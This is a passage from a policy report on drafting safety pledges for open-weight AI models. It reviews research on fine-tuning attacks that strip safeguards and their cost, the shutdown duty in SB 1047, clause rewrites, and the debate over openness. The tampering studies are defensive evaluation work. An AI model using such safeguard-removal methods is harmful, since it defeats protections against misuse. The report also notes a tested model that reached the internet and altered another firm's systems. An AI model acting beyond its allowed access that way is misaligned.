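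#### The dispute over what filtering achieved

Rosati and colleagues question whether filtering caused the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured. Models with different weights can give the same answers, but some are easier to train further than others. The researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, then fine-tuned it. After 293 updates, it scored 69.3% on the questions used in the attack, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rewriting, it had reached 58.5%. They could also make the unfiltered model slower to train than the filtered one without removing any data.

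They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker takes this into account. The experiment is too small to settle the question, since it used three runs per condition and far fewer updates than the original 10,000. On questions that weren't part of the attack, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the difference may remain.

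The paper's mathematical argument is more general. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that, by a standard measure, contains no information about the harmful task, yet learns it in a single update. A developer therefore can't infer B from having removed the data, and has to measure how quickly attackers can teach the model what it lacks. Domenic Rosati, the first author, also led the work on RepNoise, so the criticism comes from within the field.

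Researchers don't yet agree on how to make such measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in evaluation, with results that are hard to reproduce and tests that are unrealistic, because studies use different attacks, assumptions and scores. Its developers created a common set of tests and ran them on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Shared tests make it easier to compare safeguards, but a developer could also design a safeguard specifically to withstand those nine kinds.

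### What 10,000 steps cost

Ten thousand training steps are well within a serious attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took longer, about 17 hours each on two high-end processors, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost of each at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues themselves note that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

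Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The biology text in these attacks came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to build a similar dataset, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. Nobody knows how good the data has to be. An auditor should check whether a developer's figure for B includes data and expertise or only computing, since AI agents that can do engineering work may soon make the expertise cheaper too.

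Another unknown is whether the results apply to larger models. The forum post's author had found no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. The post uses a simple formula to explore the possibilities:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

C is the breaking cost of a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and k describes how quickly the cost rises with size. If a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200 to break, a model 100 times larger would cost:

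| Value of k | Breaking cost at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | $200,000 |

If both models needed the same number of steps, k would be about 1, because each step on the larger model would take roughly 100 times as much compute. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would make k smaller. They may also be better at inferring missing facts from related material the filter left in.

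### Could tamper resistance make an open release compliant?

Suppose someone argues that good enough safeguards would let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights and still keep a pledge about risk. The argument would go like this:

1. The pledge requires the developer to keep the model's risk below a threshold.
2. The release would exceed that threshold only if people could bring out a harmful capability by modifying the model.
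3. The developer can build a safeguard that holds at budget B and threshold T.
4. No likely attacker can spend more than B while the copies remain useful.
5. An attacker whose model scores no higher than T can't cause the harm that the pledge is meant to prevent.

If all five premises are true, the developer keeps the pledge without controlling any copies. The argument is valid, so its weaknesses are in the premises.

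Premise 1 applies to Seoul IV, which concerns the risk that remains when a developer decides whether to release a model, but not to clauses that require particular actions, such as monitoring users.

Premise 2 is plausible for biological weapons, where the main worry is that a model gives people knowledge they lack. It's weaker for accidents, because a model can give a hospital the wrong drug dose even if nobody has tampered with the model.

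The evidence for premise 3 comes mostly from small models and from multiple-choice questions about biology. Tests can support a claim about specified kinds of attack, but the premise covers every modification up to B. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend that developers report wider uncertainty ranges when they estimate the residual risk of an open-weight model, because that risk depends so much on whether the model's safety training survives.

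Premise 4 is the least realistic today, because a budget of a few hundred dollars excludes hardly anyone. A developer could defend a more modest version, in which the safeguard only has to last until society has better defences. For example, it might hold for three years while companies that make DNA to order improve their checks on customers. But the developer would have to show that those defences were likely to be ready in time.

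Premise 5 depends on how well the test represents the real danger. The questions in these studies measure knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them. An attacker can also supply missing information in the prompt, so the developer would have to give the model search tools and relevant documents when measuring T.

The argument therefore currently fails for a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. It could later succeed for a narrow type of knowledge, if outside testers confirmed that breaking the safeguards would cost far more than attackers could pay. The argument is unnecessary for a model that stays below T even after determined tampering, because its developer can already publish it and keep a pledge about risk.

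### Clauses that tamper resistance could satisfy

Suppose researchers did develop a safeguard that held at a high B. It would change the verdict on some clauses but not others.

| Clause | Would the safeguard be enough for downloaded copies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only with safeguards that withstand a stated amount of tampering | Yes | The weights contain the safeguard |
| Release only if the residual risk is below a threshold | Yes, if B covers the likely attackers and T reflects the risk | The developer makes this decision before publication |
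| Keep equivalent mitigations on other people's derivatives | Only for derivatives that cost no more than B to make | The safeguard survives those modifications |
| Add further mitigations if the risk later rises | No | New safeguards don't reach existing copies |
| Monitor for misuse | No | The developer still can't see prompts or answers |
| Roll back a faulty version | No | The developer still can't replace anyone's copy |
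| Ban abusive users | No | Users still don't need an account |

A strong safeguard could let Meta keep part of its promise about modified models, at least for modifications that other people make with little compute. To keep the clauses on rollback and bans, a developer would need some way to control the running copies, such as encrypted weights with expiring keys.

Monitoring and rollback also deal with harms that nobody anticipated, whereas a developer must choose what a safeguard protects against before publishing the weights. A safeguard that removed all knowledge of dangerous biology would have done nothing about the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o.

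## How to write a clause that an open releaser can keep

Safeguards inside the weights can't yet replace a developer's control over running copies, so a pledge for open releasers needs different wording from a pledge for hosts. A drafter can try the five changes below, in order, on an existing clause. The examples are invented.

| Change | Example | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
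| Move the duty before release | "We will fix every serious flaw that our testers find before we publish the weights" | The developer acts while it has the only copies | Any response to faults found later |
| Limit the duty to copies the developer controls | "We will block abusive accounts on our own services" | The full duty for hosted users | Protection against misuse of downloaded copies |
| Promise disclosure where prevention is impossible | "We will warn known hosts within three days of learning of a serious fault" | Other people's chance to protect themselves | The power to stop the harm |
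| Make open release conditional on a stated risk level | "We will publish the weights only if the model scores below 40% on this test after $1 million of tampering" | Control over the decision to publish | Protection if the test was wrong |
| Forbid open release above a stated level | "We will not publish a model that scored above 60% before we added safeguards, however well they work" | A limit that doesn't depend on safeguards | The benefits of publishing the most capable models |

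Requiring developers to act before release works for faults that tests can find. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice takes this approach. It acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models and encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. A compulsory waiting period could partly replace later monitoring. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests such a period if open models seem likely to catch up with closed ones, so that people can build the model into their defences before the weights are published.

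Some defenders of open models accept disclosure duties. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes most restrictions on open releases. But it says governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as AISI, and document why they decided to publish. An open releaser would struggle to explain why it couldn't promise to do the same voluntarily.

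A conditional release clause lets the developer count safeguards that survive tampering, so better safeguards could make a model publishable. A prohibition doesn't count them, which protects against a safeguard that passes its developer's tests and later fails, as TAR did when outsiders re-tested it. Either clause should name the test, the score and the safety margin. A stated score would address the concern, raised in AI Frontiers, that open developers could face "no clear path to compliance" when regulators leave acceptable risk undefined.

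### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would initially have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some large fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build a way to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

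The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative that is "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counts as a derivative, so the developer wouldn't have had to shut down a copy running on a stranger's computer.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had promised to clarify this. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an interim version that covered computers within the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a company running a large computing cluster. That version also excluded models people obtained under a licence that the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately.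 A standard open licence such as Apache 2.0 fits that description.

The final version dropped the licence exception and relied on the word "controlled" without defining it, so it is unclear whether the word covers a model that a third party hosts under contract. A pledge could define a controlled copy as one that the developer can stop or cut off from its users, either directly or through a contractual right.

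The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer of those clusters was using to train or run models. This puts the duty on the companies that control the computers, but a voluntary pledge can do that only if those companies sign it.

The bill's condition for release was stricter because it also covered copies the developer didn't control. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests assessed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Like the bill, a pledge should require the developer to consider what people could turn the model into before it publishes the weights,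 but should not require it to shut down copies they have downloaded.

Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning would have created a new covered model and become its developer, which sensibly limited the original developer's responsibility. But the definition of a fine-tuned derivative needed more work, because it also includes a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, it would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, which was almost certainly not the intention.

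#### What critics and supporters said

SB 1047 did not expressly prohibit open models, but a critic argued in Tech Policy Press that it "requires the impossible from open-source developers". Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company was particularly worried about open-source innovation and that the bill was very hard to fix. After Wiener adopted many amendments that Anthropic had proposed, Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* still described the bill as "a kind of purgatory for open models".

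Supporters replied that the bill left room for open releases. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, said open-source models would not be subject to an emergency shutdown. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could publish a covered model if it ran safety tests and reasonably concluded that the model had no specific, highly hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz said the amendments weakened the bill, but thought the new shutdown wording only clarified the bill's original meaning.

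Judging by the final text, the supporters were right about shutdown, but the critics had a better case on the release condition. A developer could always comply by withholding a model, but it couldn't tell from the phrase "unreasonable risk" which models it could publish.

### Three clauses rewritten

The old clauses below are typical of pledges written for hosted models. The figures in the new ones are placeholders.

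| Subject | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "We will monitor our models for misuse." | "On every service we run, we will screen prompts and answers for the misuse listed in our policy. For three years after publishing a model's weights, we will search every hub where we posted them each month for versions with weakened safeguards, and test the five most downloaded. We will answer outside reports of misuse within five working days. Every six months, we will publish what we searched, what we found and which copies we could not see." |
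| Suspension of access | "We will suspend access within 24 hours of confirming serious misuse." | "Within 24 hours of confirming that a customer has used our service for serious misuse, as our policy defines it, we will suspend that customer. Our hosting contracts will require partners to do the same at our request. Within 24 hours of receiving credible evidence that someone is seriously misusing any other copy, we will send it to the authority named in our policy and to any host we can identify. We will not publish the weights of a model if its risk stays below our threshold only because we can suspend its users." |
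| Watermarking | "We will ensure that all images from our models carry a mark." | "We will mark every image our services produce. Before publishing an image generator, we will build a mark into its weights that our detector finds in at least 95% of images made with default settings and the software named in the model card. We will not publish an unmarked version. We will publish the detection rate after compression, cropping and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and run a free public detector for five years." |

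The next table applies the sorting test to the new duties. It omits the question of whether a duty promises a result, because all of them do. The last column lists what would still bind a company that offers only downloads, as a check for empty compliance.

| New duty | Continues after publication? | What the developer needs | Binds a company that offers only downloads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen prompts and answers | Yes | Its own servers | No |
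| Search hubs and test altered versions | Yes | Public information | Yes |
| Answer reports and publish findings | Yes | Information it already has | Yes |
| Suspend customers | Yes | Control of its own users | No |
| Have partners suspend theirs | Yes | Rights under a contract | Only if it has partners |
| Pass on evidence | Yes | Information it already has | Yes |
| Withhold models that depend on suspension | No | Unpublished weights | Yes |
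| Mark images on its services | Yes | Its own servers | No |
| Build in a mark | No | Unpublished weights | Yes |
| Keep the unmarked version private | Yes | Unpublished weights | Yes |
| Publish detection rates | No | Test results | Yes |
| Run a detector | Yes | Its own servers | Yes |

The developer can perform every duty in the table, so all three clauses can be kept. Each also has parts that bind a company with no hosted service.

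Hosting contracts cover only the developer's partners. Under Apache 2.0, anyone may host the model without signing a contract, so the clause could leave out many hosts. The developer could choose a licence that requires hosts to sign a contract, though this might be hard to enforce.

The promise to withhold some models does the most to replace the old suspension clause. Under it, a developer that relies on bans to keep a model's risk acceptable could host the model but could not publish its weights.

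The watermarking clause requires the watermark to work only under stated conditions, because evidence from language models suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken watermarks built into the weights. A developer whose watermark fails the 95% test can improve it or withhold the generator.

### Wording that binds nobody

Any developer can keep a clause like "We will take appropriate steps, consistent with our release strategy, to address misuse", but only because it is almost impossible to break. Drafters may be tempted to use such a clause when they want hosts and open releasers to sign the same text.

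The drafter can check a clause for vagueness by describing conduct that would breach it. A month without a search, for example, would breach the new monitoring clause. SB 1047 similarly required developers' safety protocols to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Undefined terms can also make a clause vague. If the developer's policy never defines "serious misuse", the new suspension clause is little better than the old one.

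### Exemptions that reward publishing the weights

An exemption for open releases can give a developer a reason to publish a model that it would otherwise have to test or control. For example, the voluntary White House scheme reviews closed frontier models but apparently not open ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the scheme by comparing two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the hosted version 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 was no reason to test it less rigorously.

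One defence of the exemption is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. A review could also test a tampered version of the open model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in July, contains a similar gap. It would require companies to be able to stop a model, shut out its users and suspend particular accounts. It covers only companies that offer the model through an interface, hosted service or similar mechanism and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that offered only downloads would be exempt from the duty and its fines of up to $2 million a day. This exemption favours releases that nobody can shut down, although few companies would give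 up that much hosting revenue to avoid the duty.

In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". The bill is less clear about a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. Such a company could meet the revenue test and would then have to be able to "stop inference" of its technology, but the bill doesn't specify which copies. Limiting the requirement to copies the company controls, as SB 1047 did, would have avoided this doubt.

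A pledge that covers only the copies a developer controls also gives the developer an incentive to publish a model to escape a duty that already applies. The pledge should therefore restrict which models the developer may publish, with a clause such as "We will not publish a model's weights while we are investigating serious misuse of it, or while it has an uncorrected fault that puts it above our risk threshold."

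### Whether the new clauses protect as much

No developer could keep the old clauses for downloaded copies, so replacing them loses little protection there. It loses more if the developer could have kept the model hosted. An open releaser following the new monitoring clause would still have missed the chikungunya project that Anthropic found through its classifier. The new clauses can protect people as well as the old ones only if the release limit prevents the release of models that need a host's controls, or if openness makes people safer in other ways.

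#### The case for compensating safety

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a July open letter defending open weights, makes the second claim. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But besides their argument about equipping defenders, they say that many outside researchers can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

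Hugging Face's use of open-weight models to investigate that July's attack on its servers gives the argument about defenders some support.

AI Frontiers adds that model developers were never the only line of defence. Application makers can filter prompts, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the materials needed for weapons. But its claim that open models had caused little increase in catastrophic risk dates from August 2025, before the large gains in cyber capability in 2026.

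#### The case that nothing replaces lost control

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz argues that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, because people can easily remove their restrictions. He thinks most arguments for the safety of open-source software don't carry over to open weights. Writing in the summer of 2026, he expected open models to match Claude Mythos within about a year. Society could then repair enough vulnerabilities in time, suffer the attacks, or find a way to make the models safe, though he considers that last option impossible.

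Amodei took a milder position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning open weights as a category. But he disputes the letter's claim that broad access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

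Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open ones.

#### The best replies

Supporters of open weights can reply that restraint by one developer mainly weakens defenders, a view that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This is persuasive if attackers can already download an equally capable model. It's much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of danger, because its developer decides whether attackers can download one at all. MacCarthy also doubts that attackers would easily get models a government had banned, since US law can be enforced against the main hubs and cloud companies.

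The best reply to the case for openness is that a developer can provide many of the benefits without publishing the weights. Mowshowitz mentions giving researchers direct access to a model's internals, though he warns against repeating the leak of the first Llama model. Defenders can also get early hosted access, as Z.ai's partners did with GLM-5.3. Supporters of openness could fairly answer that the developer would then choose its own critics, and that a small hospital or a company under attack might not get access.

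The two sides also disagree about when to act. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A host can wait for evidence of harm and then restrict its model, but an open releaser can no longer act on that evidence by the time it appears. This is a strong reason to set the release limit in advance.

The argument that the safety benefits of openness make up for its risks is strongest for software flaws, which defenders can use an open model to find and repair, and weakest for biology. A drafter can therefore set separate release limits for each risk. Outside scrutiny shouldn't count towards a developer's duty to monitor or suspend users, because it depends on other people choosing to help. A developer that wants credit for supporting defenders can promise them early access for a stated period.

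Amodei and Mowshowitz would probably prefer different release limits. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks tests should settle whether developers can mitigate the risks of open weights. He mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as one promising method. His position fits a conditional release clause, which would let a developer publish a capable model once its safeguards had passed testing. Mowshowitz accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the capability level at which publishing a model becomes too dangerous. Above that level, his argument supports a prohibition, because he doesn't believe any safeguard would hold.
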